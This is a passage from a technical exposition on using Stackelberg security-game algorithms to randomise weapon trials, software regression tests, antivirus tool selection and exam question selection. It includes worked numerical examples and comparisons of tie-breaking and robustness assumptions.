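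The program represents the attacker's choice with a yes-or-no variable for each target, exactly one of which must be "yes". One constraint keeps the total coverage within the number of patrols, and another ensures that the attacker could not do better by striking any other target. Subject to these limits, the program maximises the defender's payoff. A standard solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which combine yes-or-no variables with continuous ones, can find the answer. In tests with 3,000 targets and 25 patrols, ERASER took about 13 minutes on 2009 hardware.

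ORIGAMI is faster still, but it requires that extra coverage always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. It sorts the targets by how much the attacker would gain from hitting each one unprotected. It then adds them to the attack set one by one, raising the coverage of those already in the set until the attacker is indifferent between them and the new target. When too little coverage remains to add the next target, ORIGAMI spreads the rest so that the attacker stays indifferent.

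For the munition, with perfect detection, the steps are as follows.

| Scenario to admit | Expected loss | Jamming | Traffic | Lost link | Smoke | Total coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 8 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Lost link | 6 | 0.400 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0.650 |
| Smoke | 4 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0 | 1.433 |
| Low cloud | 2 | 0.800 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 2.717 |

Adding low cloud, in the last row, would take more than two trials, so the tester leaves it out. After adding smoke, the tester has 0.567 of a trial left. Dividing this among the four scenarios in inverse proportion to their values lowers the expected loss from 4 to 3.12 and gives the same coverage as the equalising rule. ORIGAMI also stops if a target's coverage reaches 1, because no further patrol can make that target less attractive. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues used ORIGAMI to solve a game with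 a million targets and 10,000 patrols in an hour and a half.

If each trial tests a single scenario and no constraints complicate the allocation, a tester can easily compute the probabilities for a problem of any realistic size, but agreeing on the values and detection chances will take far longer.

### Several kinds of follower

The airport police did not know whether they faced well-funded terrorists or amateurs. The model therefore gives each type of attacker its own payoffs and a probability of appearing. The older method merges the types into a single follower, and each of that follower's options assigns a target to every type. With 10 targets and 4 types, there are 10,000 options, and the method must solve a linear program for each one.

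DOBSS, the solver originally behind ARMOR, keeps the types separate. Each type has its own yes-or-no variables marking which target it chooses, and the program weights the defender's payoff against each type by that type's probability. Forty of these variables replace 10,000 linear programs. In runs of this size with one patrol, Jain and colleagues found that DOBSS took about half a second on average, compared with almost an hour and a half for the older method. A version of ERASER took a quarter of a second.

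Even so, Korzhyk and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard in general when there are several types. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. Such an algorithm exists only if P = NP, which is still an open question.

Types can change a test plan considerably. In the two-scenario example, with one trial, the residual loss was 10 − 8c for jamming and 3 + 2c for rain. Suppose some possible enemies have jammers, while the others can only wait for rain. If the chance of facing an enemy with jammers is above 20%, the tester should keep the jamming trial at c = 0.7, with an expected loss of 4.4. Below 20%, the tester should always test rain. At 10%, the expected loss is then 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. Estimates of 19% and 21% therefore lead to very different plans, although the expected losses are almost the same. A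 tester who is unsure of the estimate may prefer to keep c = 0.7, which limits the expected loss to 4.4 whichever enemy appears.

### Range days that cannot take every combination

Trials often share a range day, a day on which the test team has the range and its equipment. Suppose scenarios A, B and C are equally valuable, detection is perfect, and the tester has one range day with time for two trials. If the range can stage any pair, the tester chooses each pair with probability 1/3. Each scenario then has coverage of 2/3 and a residual loss of one third of its value.

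Now suppose A and B cannot share a day, perhaps because A needs the range's jammers on and B needs a clear radio channel. Only two full plans remain, A with C and B with C. No plan contains both A and B, so their coverage probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, and at least one of them is 1/2 or less. The tester's best strategy is to toss a coin between the two plans, which gives an expected loss of half the value. C is tested every time, but its extra coverage cannot be transferred to A or B.

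A program that only checked the total coverage would still set the coverage of each scenario at 2/3 and calculate a loss of one third. The same problem arises when air marshals fly tours. A marshal who can only cover flights 1 and 2 or flights 2 and 3 cannot give flights 1 and 3 a 50% chance each without always covering flight 2. ERASER-C, the version of ERASER for such cases, assigns probabilities to tours and calculates the coverage of each flight from them. It would find the correct loss of one half for A, B and C.

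ERASER-C can still overstate coverage when there are several days to fill. Suppose six equally valuable scenarios fall into two groups of three, each with its own equipment. The tester has three range days, and each day can take any two scenarios from the same group. ERASER-C could assign half a day to each of the six possible pairs. This uses all three days, and because every scenario belongs to two pairs, each appears to have coverage of 1. No real calendar can achieve this, because testing all three scenarios in a group takes two days, so testing all six takes four. Three days can cover at most five scenarios, and the best lottery leaves each one out with probability 1/6. ERASER-C would give a residual loss of zero, when the true loss is one sixth of a scenario's value.

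Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues warn of this problem for tours of two flights. Suppose each flight is a point and each tour is a line joining two points. If the lines form a loop with an odd number of sides, like the triangles in the six-scenario example, the computed coverage may be impossible to carry out. They found simple methods could come close to the intended coverage on realistic flight data, but a tester should still build the actual calendar before quoting a guarantee.

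Once a range day can hold three scenarios, finding the best lottery becomes NP-hard. With 30 scenarios of equal value, ten range days and a list of the triples that the range can stage, the loss can fall to zero if and only if ten triples on the list cover all 30 scenarios without overlap. Deciding whether such triples exist is a standard NP-hard problem when the numbers of scenarios and days can grow without limit. An algorithm that always found the best lottery would also solve this problem, by showing whether the loss can reach zero.

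This limits air marshal scheduling more than weapons testing. Sinha and colleagues report that the best exact method for scheduling marshals could handle about 200 flights, but about 3,500 international flights left the United States each day, so they turned to approximations. A weapon programme that has narrowed its list to a few dozen scenarios has a much smaller problem to solve.

### Generating plans as needed

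When there are too many plans to list but coverage probabilities alone are unreliable, a solver can generate plans one at a time. It starts with a few plans and finds the best lottery over them. It then finds the mix of scenarios that would cause the greatest loss under that lottery, and looks for the plan that does best against this mix. If adding that plan would lower the loss, the solver adds it and repeats. If no plan would lower the loss, the current lottery is the best possible, even counting lotteries that use plans the solver never examined.

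The munition shows how this works. There are ten possible pairs of scenarios, and the solver starts with only one, jamming and traffic.

| Plans available | Expected loss | Scenarios the follower exploits | Plan added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming and traffic | 6 | Lost link | Jamming and lost link |
| Two plans | 4 | Smoke | Traffic and smoke |
| Three plans | 3.43 | Traffic or lost link | Traffic and lost link |
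| Four plans | 3.12 | Any of the top four | None |

In the first two rounds, other plans would have done equally well against the follower's choice, and selecting them would have led to the same loss through different steps. The steps taken here end with the four plans that systematic sampling produced, and the other six pairs never enter the calculation.

The difficult step is finding the next plan, because it has to satisfy every constraint on the range. The advantage is that the solver only considers plans that the test team can carry out. IRIS later adopted ASPEN, an algorithm of this kind, which An and Tambe say schedules marshals for thousands of flights a day. That is hard to reconcile with the limit of 200 flights in Sinha and colleagues. The lower figure is the safer guide to what an exact method can do with complicated tours. When the attacker also has too many options to list,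 as with routes through a city's streets, a "double oracle" method generates options for both players in turn.

### Patrols and trials

The correspondence with test planning is close enough to reuse the algorithms, but every element needs an adjustment.

| Security game | Test planning | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Target, such as a flight | Scenario | A trial of one scenario can reveal a fault in another |
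| Patrol | Trial | A patrol can stop an attack, while a trial only finds a fault |
| Schedule, such as a tour | Range day | Schedules repeat, while a weapon may have one main set of trials |
| Attacker | Follower | A failure process does not respond to the schedule |

If engineers repair only half the faults that trials reveal, the expected loss in the range-day example rises from one third of the value to two thirds when every pair is possible, and from one half to three quarters when A and B cannot share a day. The tester can account for this by multiplying each detection chance by the chance of a repair. This may also change the tester's priorities, because a fault in a steering program is usually easier to repair before fielding than a fault in the seeker's hardware.

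A repair also lasts, unlike a patrol, which protects a target only while present. Once engineers have fixed the jamming fault, testers can leave jamming out of later trials and use the budget for other tests. The security models have no equivalent, because the airport needs as much protection next month as today.

The connection between scenarios is harder to accommodate. Suppose A and B often fail for the same reason, so that testing either one has an even chance of revealing the other's fault. Even if they cannot both be tested on the same day, choosing between them by coin toss now leaves an expected loss of one quarter of the value instead of one half.

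ERASER and ORIGAMI cannot represent such connections in general, since they assume that covering one target has no effect on the others. Generating plans still works, because each plan can have its own residual loss for every scenario. But the search for the next plan becomes harder, and someone has to estimate how much each trial reveals about every other scenario.

### When the follower cannot see the probabilities

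Undercover marshals are hard to observe, and so are most military tests. If the follower cannot see the tester's probabilities, the two players effectively move at the same time. The tester then wants a strategy that responds well to what the follower is likely to do. This is the idea behind a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

With single-scenario trials, the Stackelberg strategy already qualifies. Korzhyk and colleagues also give a stronger result for interchangeable patrols that can each cover any single target. The defender then has only one optimal set of coverage probabilities, provided that no fully covered target would give the attacker its equilibrium payoff. The munition meets this condition, so 0.688 for jamming, 0.610 for traffic and so on is the only optimal coverage, whether or not the enemy is watching. Different lotteries can produce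 that coverage.

Tours can break the equivalence. In one of their examples, a single marshal flies either a tour with targets 1 and 2 or a tour with targets 3 and 4, and the attacker never wants to strike 3 or 4. The defender would much rather face an attack on target 1 than on target 2. If the attacker is watching, the defender assigns the marshal to the first tour half the time. This keeps target 1 just attractive enough for the attacker to strike it, and the defender gets 9.5. If the attacker is not watching, the defender has no reason to use the second tour, so the marshal always flies the first. The attacker then strikes target 2, and the defender gets −2.

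The example depends on the marshal being unable to cover target 2 without target 1. A test team can usually leave a trial out of a range day, which restores the equivalence. The equivalence could still fail if one trial unavoidably tests two scenarios. For example, a trial of jamming with decoys might also test jamming alone. Korzhyk and colleagues ran experiments on games with such restrictions and found that the two strategies conflicted in only a tiny fraction of them.

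An attacker that can strike twice causes more trouble. Another of their examples has one sensitive target, where the defender loses 11 from an attack without protection and 10 with it, and two other targets, where protection reduces the loss from 3 to 0. If the attacker is watching, the defender covers the sensitive target with probability 2/3, which persuades the attacker to strike the other two. If the attacker isn't watching, it will strike the sensitive target regardless, so the defender does better to leave that target unprotected and cover each of the others half the time.

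A weapon tester could face the same choice. Suppose trials of the most dangerous scenario rarely led to a successful repair. Publicising frequent trials of it might persuade an enemy to look for weaknesses in other scenarios, but if the enemy never heard of them, the money would be better spent testing scenarios with repairable faults. The tester has to know which situation applies and cannot work this out from the mathematics.

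The case for a lottery also depends on how often the game is played. An and Tambe discuss marathons and other public events that happen too rarely for an attacker to learn the defender's probabilities. For these events, a plan drawn from the best lottery does not necessarily do better than the best fixed plan, and researchers have developed algorithms to find the fixed plan instead. A weapon with one set of live trials is in a similar position. If the enemy cannot learn or infer a fixed plan, the case for a lottery is weaker.

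### Uncertain values and imperfect followers

The models so far require exact values, which neither police nor testers have. The tester can instead give each value a range and prepare for the worst case within it. Since the residual loss rises with the value, the tester uses the top of each range.

Suppose the engineers think smoke over the target could be worth anything from 4 to 8. With perfect detection, using 8 raises smoke's coverage from 0.221 to 0.516 and keeps the expected loss to at most 3.87 anywhere in that range. The original lottery leaves an expected loss of 3.12 if smoke is worth 4 and 6.23 if it is worth 8. The tester therefore accepts an expected loss 0.75 higher if smoke is worth 4 in exchange for one 2.36 lower if it is worth 8. Applying the same percentage margin to every scenario would not change the coverage, which depends only on the scenarios' relative values.

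The tester may also be uncertain about the follower's aims. An enemy might care more about embarrassing the weapon's owner than about the harm the tester has in mind. If the tester minimises its own largest possible loss, that limit holds whatever the enemy wants, although a tester who understood the enemy's motives could sometimes do better.

Trials can also be cancelled. When the Los Angeles transit police tried out randomised patrols, lost travelers and arrests kept interrupting the officers, so the developers put the schedules on smartphones and had them update automatically. If each planned trial of the munition has a 10% chance of cancellation, the original lottery leaves an expected loss of 3.81 for jamming. Recalculating the lottery to account for that chance lowers the worst expected loss to 3.43. If bad weather is more likely to cancel some trials than others, the tester needs a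 separate probability for each.

Real opponents also make mistakes. PROTECT models these with quantal response, in which the attacker usually prefers better targets but sometimes picks worse ones. In a zero-sum game such mistakes can only help the tester, because every choice other than the best response causes less harm. The tester could try to exploit them, though the gains may be small.

In the two-scenario example, suppose the follower chooses each scenario with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of that scenario's residual loss. The best probability of a jamming trial is then 0.765 instead of 0.7, which lowers the expected loss from 4.4 to 4.31. If the follower is fully rational, however, it chooses rain and the loss is 4.53, so the tester would be risking an increase of 0.13 in the loss for a reduction of 0.09.

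Mistakes are more dangerous when the players' interests only partly conflict, because the leader may rely on the follower to make a particular choice. In the commitment game, the leader gets 2.5 only if an indifferent follower chooses right. A robust version of the equilibrium leaves a margin for error. If the leader plays top with probability 0.4, the follower gains 0.2 more from right than from left, so it will still choose right unless it misjudges the difference by more than 0.2. This margin lowers the leader's payoff to 2.4.

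Margins of this kind still depend on the follower knowing the leader's strategy and responding almost correctly. Kim and colleagues (2026) list better guarantees against weaker and more realistic attackers as an open problem.

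## Software regression tests: when developers know the schedule

Regression testing means rerunning old tests after programmers change software, to check that what worked before still works. The collection of tests grows with the software, and testers facing a deadline can usually run only some of them. Kukreja, Halfond and Tambe (2013), in *Randomizing regression tests using game theory*, propose choosing which tests to run with a solver built for security games. This is the most direct application of those methods to choosing among tests when only some can be run.

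The follower here is a developer, who acts before the tests take place and often knows which tests will run. A developer who is short of time can submit poorly checked code for a feature that nobody will test, and plan to fix it later. The developer can do this without wanting the software to fail. *Game and Decision Models for Software Testing* (Ruggeri and Soyer, 2017) summarises the proposal and describes the developer's reward as credit for finishing quickly.

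Choosing tests uniformly at random would stop developers from knowing what to skip, but it would treat every test as equally important. Kukreja and colleagues therefore weight the choice using ERASER, which computes a coverage probability for each target.

### Five requirements and one test

The paper's example has five requirements, or things the software must do, and the tester can test only one. The developer picks one requirement and submits insufficiently tested code for it. The numbers are payoffs instead of losses, so higher is better.

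| Requirement | Tester's payoff if tested | Tester's payoff if untested | Developer's payoff if tested | Developer's payoff if untested | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −10 | −7 | 4 | 0.1398 |
| 2 | 7 | −4 | −1 | 3 | 0.1344 |
| 3 | 6 | −1 | −6 | 5 | 0.2307 |
| 4 | 9 | −9 | −3 | 7 | 0.4538 |
| 5 | 9 | −9 | −10 | 3 | 0.0414 |

A developer who neglects requirement 4 has an expected payoff of 0.4538 × (−3) + 0.5462 × 7 = 2.46. The coverage probabilities make the expected payoff the same for neglecting any other requirement, much as the munition's lottery equalised residual losses.

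However, coverage no longer follows how much a fault harms the tester. The tester loses 9 from an untested fault in either requirement 4 or requirement 5, but requirement 4 gets eleven times the coverage. The developer gains more from neglecting requirement 4 and loses less if caught, so more testing is needed to deter the developer from neglecting it. Requirement 1, where a missed fault harms the tester most, gets only 14% of the tests.

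The next table compares this lottery with a uniform one, in which each requirement has a 20% chance of being tested.

| Requirement neglected | Developer, weighted lottery | Tester, weighted lottery | Developer, uniform lottery | Tester, uniform lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.46 | −8.32 | 1.8 | −7.6 |
| 2 | 2.46 | −2.52 | 2.2 | −1.8 |
| 3 | 2.46 | 0.61 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 2.46 | −0.83 | 5 | −5.4 |
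| 5 | 2.46 | −8.26 | 0.4 | −5.4 |

The conference slides print the tester's uniform payoff for requirement 2 as −.18, but the payoffs give −4 + 0.2 × 11 = −1.8.

Under the uniform lottery, the developer neglects requirement 4 and the tester gets −5.4. A fixed plan that always tests requirement 4 does better, because the developer then neglects requirement 3 and the tester gets −1. Every other fixed plan leaves requirement 4 untested and gives the tester −9. The weighted lottery gives the tester 0.61 if the developer neglects requirement 3, which is better than any of these results.

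### The developer's tie

But the developer has no reason to prefer requirement 3, since all five have the same payoff of 2.46. If the developer chooses requirement 1 instead, the tester gets −8.32, far worse than the −1 from always testing requirement 4. The figure of 0.61 depends on the assumption, built into a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, that the developer breaks ties in the tester's favour.

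The method normally produces ties like this. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018) point out in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* that an efficient solver avoids giving any target more coverage than it needs, which usually leaves the attacker indifferent between several targets. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that if a game's payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader's best commitment is unique and either involves no randomising or leaves the follower another best response that is worse for the leader. In the software example, the difference between the best and worst of these responses is almost 9 points.

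Zero-sum games are an exception, because the tester's loss is the same however the follower breaks a tie. In the munition game, the follower is also indifferent between four scenarios, but the tester loses 3.12 in each.

The usual defence of the favourable tie-break is that the leader can make the preferred response slightly more attractive. Suppose the tester takes 0.8 percentage points of coverage from requirement 3 and spreads them over the other four. Neglecting requirement 3 is then worth 2.55 to the developer, and neglecting any other requirement is worth 2.45. A rational developer therefore neglects requirement 3, and the tester gets 0.56, only 0.05 less than under the favourable tie-break.

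This works if the tester knows the developer's payoffs. Suppose neglecting requirement 1 when nobody tests it is worth 4.2 to the developer, not 4. After the adjustment, neglecting it is worth 2.62, which is more than 2.55, so the developer neglects it and the tester gets −8.31. A 5% error in one number, which only the developer really knows, lowers the tester's payoff by almost 9 points.

Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, propose a way to plan for such errors. The leader assumes that the follower may choose any response within some margin of the best one, and prepares for whichever of these is worst for the leader. This covers mistaken payoffs, poor observation of the leader's strategy and misjudgement by the follower. They prove that, apart from degenerate cases, a small margin reduces the leader's payoff only slightly. In large games, even approximating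 the robust strategy closely can be NP-hard, but the computation is easy with five requirements.

| Tester's strategy | Tester's payoff if the model is right | Tester's worst payoff for any choice |
|---|---|---|
| Always test requirement 4 | −1 | −10 |
| Uniform lottery | −5.4 | −7.6 |
| Weighted lottery, favourable tie-break | 0.61 | −8.32 |
| Weighted lottery, margin of 0.1 | 0.56 | −8.31 |
| Weighted lottery, margin of 1 | 0.07 | −8.16 |
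| Minimax lottery | −1 | −4.29 |

With a margin of 1, an error in the developer's untested payoff for requirement 1 would alone change the developer's choice only if the true value were above 5.18, rather than the assumed 4. If the model is right, the tester still does better than with the best fixed plan. The fixed plan is also sensitive to this payoff. If it were above 5, the developer would switch from neglecting requirement 3 to neglecting requirement 1, and the tester would get −10.

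The minimax lottery is calculated without using the developer's payoffs. It tests requirement 1 with probability 0.476 and requirements 4 and 5 with probability 0.262 each. If the model is right, the developer neglects requirement 3 and the tester gets −1, the same as under the best fixed plan, but the worst possible result is less than half as bad. A tester who knows little about the developer's incentives should prefer it to the equilibrium lottery, whose 1.61-point advantage depends on guesses about those incentives.

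### Tests that cover several requirements

Even with the right payoffs, the tester may be unable to steer the developer if one test covers several requirements at once. Guo and colleagues give an example with four targets and a single patrol, which covers either targets 1, 2 and 3 or only target 4. The attacker gains 1, 2 or 3 respectively by striking one of the first three targets when it is uncovered, and loses the same amount when it is covered. If the patrol covers that group half the time, striking any of the three is worth 0 to the attacker on average.

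The equilibrium assumes that the attacker then strikes target 2, which gives the defender 50. But the defender can't make the attacker choose target 2 by adjusting its coverage, because covering the group slightly less makes target 3 the most attractive, and covering it slightly more makes target 1 the most attractive. The defender gets about 0 in either case. The most it can guarantee is about 8.8, by covering the group 9 times out of 14 and letting the attacker strike target 4.

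In simulations of ten kinds of game with 400 to 800 targets, Guo and colleagues found that the defender's equilibrium payoff was higher than the defender could secure in 18% to 38% of games. In 4% to 14%, another strategy guaranteed the defender more than the equilibrium strategy did. They also prove that the problem goes away if the defender can drop any target from a patrol, as long as the target that the attacker strikes in the equilibrium has some coverage. A tester who runs a separate test for each requirement can drop any requirement from a round of testing, but one who relies on end-to-end tests, which run the whole program, often cannot.

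### Does the lottery deter bad code?

Kukreja and colleagues hope that their method will deter developers from submitting insufficiently tested code. In the five-requirement example, the method mainly changes which requirement the developer neglects, because the developer has no option to do everything properly. Even if that option existed and had a payoff of 0, the developer would still do better by neglecting a requirement, for an average payoff of 2.46.

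To remove the temptation, the tester must test each requirement often enough that the developer gains nothing by neglecting it. The necessary coverage is the gain from escaping detection divided by the sum of that gain and the penalty for being caught. For requirement 4 this is 7/(7 + 3), or 70%. The five requirements together need about 2.5 tests per release, so one test is not enough, however it is allocated. The tester could instead run two tests for half the releases and three for the rest.

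The slides also show a game with a single requirement, in which the developer can submit fully tested code. The tester's payoff comes first.

| | Insufficiently tested code | Fully tested code |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 5, −3 | −1, 1 |
| Don't test | −5, 5 | 2, −1 |

Testing 60% of the time makes the developer indifferent between good and bad code, since both give the developer a payoff of 0.2. The tester's expected payoff is 1 if the code is bad and 0.2 if it is good. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium breaks ties in the tester's favour, so the developer submits bad code, which is the opposite of what the method is for. The slides use the same eight numbers for an airport with two terminals, where a defender may well value catching an attacker. A software project should value good code more than catching bad code, and its payoffs need to reflect that.

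A developer in a hurry may also neglect several requirements at once. In the five-requirement example, every requirement is worth neglecting under both lotteries. If the payoffs are additive, a developer who neglects all five leaves the tester with −19.3 under the weighted lottery and −19.8 under the uniform one, so almost all the benefit of choosing the weights carefully is lost.

### Evidence and related games

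In their abstract, Kukreja and colleagues call the work a "new ideas paper" with an example application. They did not try the method on a real project. They planned to build a testing framework and evaluate it on open-source software, but no published results have been found. Ruggeri and Soyer, who summarised the model four years later, give no results either. It is therefore still unknown whether randomising tests makes developers check their code more carefully.

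Ruggeri and Soyer also describe a 2001 game by Feijs in which an implementer and a tester each choose to do good or bad work. The implementer's payoff is listed first.

| | Tester does bad work | Tester does good work |
|---|---|---|
| Implementer does bad work | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Implementer does good work | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player scores one point more for good work than for bad work, whatever the other does. So both do good work and score 1, although each would score 2 if both did bad work. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the customer benefits from the players' failure to cooperate. The result is the same if the implementer moves first and the tester sees the quality of the code before deciding how hard to test.

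A lottery would be useless in Feijs's game, because the implementer earns more by delivering nearly error-free software and so already prefers good work. In Kukreja and colleagues' model, by contrast, the developer earns more by finishing early. A manager who can change how developers are rewarded may therefore achieve more than a tester who changes the schedule. Ruggeri and Soyer suggest analysing such games with adversarial risk analysis, in which a player assigns probabilities to the opponent's payoffs instead of assuming exact values.

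MacQueen, Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection*, come closer to an empirical test, though of a different problem. An organisation can run only a few of 86 antivirus tools, and attackers exploit whatever those tools tend to miss. MacQueen and colleagues estimated each tool's detection rates from 3,515 malicious files labelled by the software vulnerability involved. They measured harm by a published severity score and counted false alarms against the defender. Their solver then found the best lottery over sets of tools. Payoffs closer to zero are better.

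| Maximum number of tools | Best fixed set | Best lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.528 | −2.341 |
| 2 | −2.601 | −2.270 |
| 3 | −2.599 | −2.269 |
| 4 | −2.591 | −2.269 |

One tool drawn from the best lottery does better than the best fixed set of up to four. But as in the airport simulations, the lottery was certain to do at least as well as a fixed choice. The data give an idea of how large the advantage might be, about a third with one tool and an eighth with two or more.

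MacQueen and colleagues use the small-shift argument to defend the favourable tie-break and treat the assumption as essentially harmless, but their own payoffs show why that is risky. They use a vulnerability's exploitability score as the attacker's cost, assuming that a high score means a difficult attack. In the standard scoring system, a high score means an easy attack, so the model assigns the highest costs to the attacks that are easiest to carry out. The lottery also did better when they set the attacker's costs to zero, so the general finding still holds. But an organisation that used the published probabilities would be relying on a model that gets the attacker's preferences wrong.

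### Retesting updates to weapon software

An update to a weapon's software raises the same problem as a new release of an ordinary program. The contractor changes the code, the test team has a few days on the test equipment, and the contractor's engineers may know which old tests the team will skip. No published account describes a weapon programme that randomises such retests, but several features of the software model fit these retests better than a weapon's first live trials.

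It is easier to keep the test schedule secret from a contractor than from an enemy. The test team can wait to draw the tests until the contractor has delivered the final code. A leak after that cannot help the contractor, who has already decided what to check, but an enemy could still use the test records years later to find untested functions.

A contractor that delivers a software update every few months can learn roughly how often each function gets tested, as the Stackelberg model requires. Repeated updates also let the test team judge its results over many random draws instead of one.

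The penalty for failing a test matters as much as the number of tests. Suppose a contractor saves $100,000 by skipping its own checks on the data link, but would end up $900,000 worse off if a retest exposed the neglect. A 10% chance of a retest that always finds the fault is enough to make skipping unprofitable. If the retest finds the fault only half the time, the chance must be 20%. If the government instead pays the contractor to repair whatever the retest finds, no amount of testing will make skipping unprofitable. The test team should assume that its estimate of the savings is wrong, and either leave a generous margin or use the minimax lottery.

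A full test flight exercises navigation, target recognition and the data link together, so the test team may be unable to change the coverage of one function alone. The team can vary coverage more freely by testing individual functions in simulation, provided the simulator can reveal the relevant faults.

Many faults in an update will be honest mistakes, which do not depend on what the contractor expects the team to test. A change to the navigation code is more likely to break navigation than something unrelated. The test team should use that knowledge, for example by always retesting the functions that the update changed and choosing its remaining tests at random from the other functions. The contractor then has good reason to check the changed functions, because it knows the team will test them, and it cannot count on any other function going untested.

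## Exam questions: testing when the question pool has leaked

A contractor that knows the full list of retests can also prepare for particular ones, like a student who memorises the answers to leaked exam questions. Li and Conitzer (2017) analyse the student's case in *Game-Theoretic Question Selection for Tests*, which extends their 2013 conference paper. They assume that every question the tester could ask is public, and that the tester's only advantage is that nobody can memorise all the answers. The first assumption is close to the truth for driving-licence tests and the TOEFL English exam, whose questions are easy to find online.

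### The exam game

The tester has a pool of questions and can put t of them on the exam. As leader, the tester commits to a probability distribution over sets of t questions. The test taker, as follower, knows these probabilities and decides which answers to memorise before seeing the exam.

The tester knows how common each type of test taker is, but not which type will take the exam. Each type has a set of hard questions that it can answer only by memorising the answers, and it can memorise at most m answers. In a scored exam, the test taker loses points for each hard question on the exam whose answer it has not memorised, and the tester wants to make this loss as large as possible. In a pass-or-fail exam, one wrong answer means failure, and the tester wants to fail everyone who cannot answer the whole pool without memorising.

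Suppose there is only one type of test taker, which finds ten questions hard and can memorise the answers to three of them. If the exam consists of one question drawn at random from the ten, the test taker fails with probability 0.70. If it consists of two, the test taker passes only when it has memorised both. That is true of 3 of the 45 possible pairs, so the probability of failure is 42/45, or about 0.93. If the exam always uses the same two questions, the test taker memorises both answers and always passes.

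| Questions on the exam | Chance of failing, fixed exam | Chance of failing, random exam | Questions missed, fixed exam | Average missed, random exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.93 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.8 |

Randomising stops mattering in the pass-or-fail exam once there are four questions, because the test taker can memorise only three answers and so cannot learn all of even a fixed exam. In the scored exam, randomising still raises the average number of misses from 1 to 2.8.

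No lottery over pairs of questions can catch the test taker with probability higher than 0.93, because a test taker who memorises three of the ten answers at random passes any given pair with probability 1/15. But choosing pairs uniformly works this well only because all ten questions are hard. If the pool also contained 30 questions that the test taker could already answer, two questions drawn uniformly from all 40 would catch it only 32% of the time.

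### Why the game reduces to a zero-sum game

The tester and the test taker may have very different stakes in the result. For example, a tester might care much more about failing one type of unqualified driver than another, even if both types are equally eager to pass. Li and Conitzer prove that these differences do not change the tester's best strategies. They multiply each type's payoffs by the tester's stake in that type divided by the type's own stake. Because this number is positive, the scaling does not change which answers a test taker of that type prefers to memorise. In the rescaled game, the tester loses whatever the test taker gains, so the tester can use the minimax strategy of this zero-sum game.

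This avoids two problems that arose with the software developer. The tester does not need to know how much each type wants to pass, and the result does not depend on how an indifferent test taker breaks a tie.

The argument holds only if both players weigh the questions in the same proportions. Li, Conitzer and Korzhyk (2016), in *Catcher-Evader Games*, consider scored exams in which the points a test taker loses on a question may differ from the importance the tester attaches to it. No single constant per type can then make the payoffs cancel.

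Suppose a contractor can prepare for either jamming or rain, and the tester has one trial. The tester is equally keen to expose either fault, but the contract penalises a failure under jamming three times as heavily. An even lottery exposes a fault half the time. If the tester instead tries jamming with probability 0.26, the contractor still prepares for jamming, because 3 × 0.26 is more than 0.74, and the trial exposes the rain fault 74% of the time. But if the jamming penalty is actually only twice as heavy, the contractor prepares for rain and the trial exposes a fault only 26% of the time. When the penalties differ, the tester again has to choose between exploiting a guess about the contractor and using the safer even lottery.

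Li and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a Nash equilibrium for such games. It needed few rounds of calculation in their experiments, but they could not prove that it always would. They also prove that if the tester and the test taker choose strategies from different equilibria, those two strategies still form an equilibrium, so the tester does not need to guess which equilibrium the test taker is using.

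The reduction to a zero-sum game also depends on the tester moving first. In Li and Conitzer's counterexample, the exam has one question from a pool of two. Test takers are of two equally common types, and each type finds both questions hard and can memorise one answer. The tester loses 100 if type 1 passes and 1 if type 2 passes, while type 1 gains 1 from passing and type 2 gains 100. If the tester commits first, it asks each question half the time, and the test taker's payoff averages 25.25 over the two types.

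Now suppose the test taker commits first, before learning its type. It announces that it will memorise question 1 if it is type 1 and question 2 if it is type 2. The tester cares far more about catching type 1, so it asks question 2. Type 2 always passes, and the test taker's average payoff rises to 50. The rescaling fails because the test taker is sacrificing one type to benefit the other, and multiplying the types' payoffs by different constants changes whether that sacrifice is worthwhile. When each type responds separately to the tester's commitment, neither type is sacrificed for the other.

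### Scored exams are easy to solve

In a scored exam, the test taker's expected loss depends only on each question's coverage probability. For each type of test taker, this loss is the sum of score times coverage probability over the hard questions that type has not memorised. The tester's problem is therefore a linear program with one coverage probability per question and one guaranteed loss per type.

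The guarantee has to hold whichever answers the test taker memorises, which creates too many constraints to list. A type with 100 hard questions and room for 10 answers can fill its memory in about 17 trillion ways. Li and Conitzer instead use a separation oracle, a procedure that either finds a constraint a proposed solution breaks or confirms that there is none. For each type, it sorts the hard questions by score times coverage and checks the guarantee against a test taker who memorises the top 10. If the guarantee holds in that case, it holds for every other choice of answers. Linear programs with a fast separation oracle can be solved in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size.

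Their software starts with a few constraints, solves the program, adds any constraint the oracle finds violated, and solves it again. This resembles generating plans as needed, except that the solver adds the follower's options one at a time instead of the leader's. Once the tester has the coverage probabilities, they can build the exams by systematic sampling, as in the munition example.

### Pass-or-fail exams depend on combinations

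Coverage probabilities alone do not determine the chance of passing a pass-or-fail exam. Suppose a test taker finds four questions hard and can memorise the answers to two of them, and the exam asks two of the four. One tester tosses a coin to decide whether to ask questions 1 and 2 or questions 3 and 4. Another uses all six possible pairs equally often. Both testers ask each question half the time.

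| Tester's lottery | Coverage of each question | Average questions missed | Chance of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| All six pairs | 1/2 | 1 | 5/6 |

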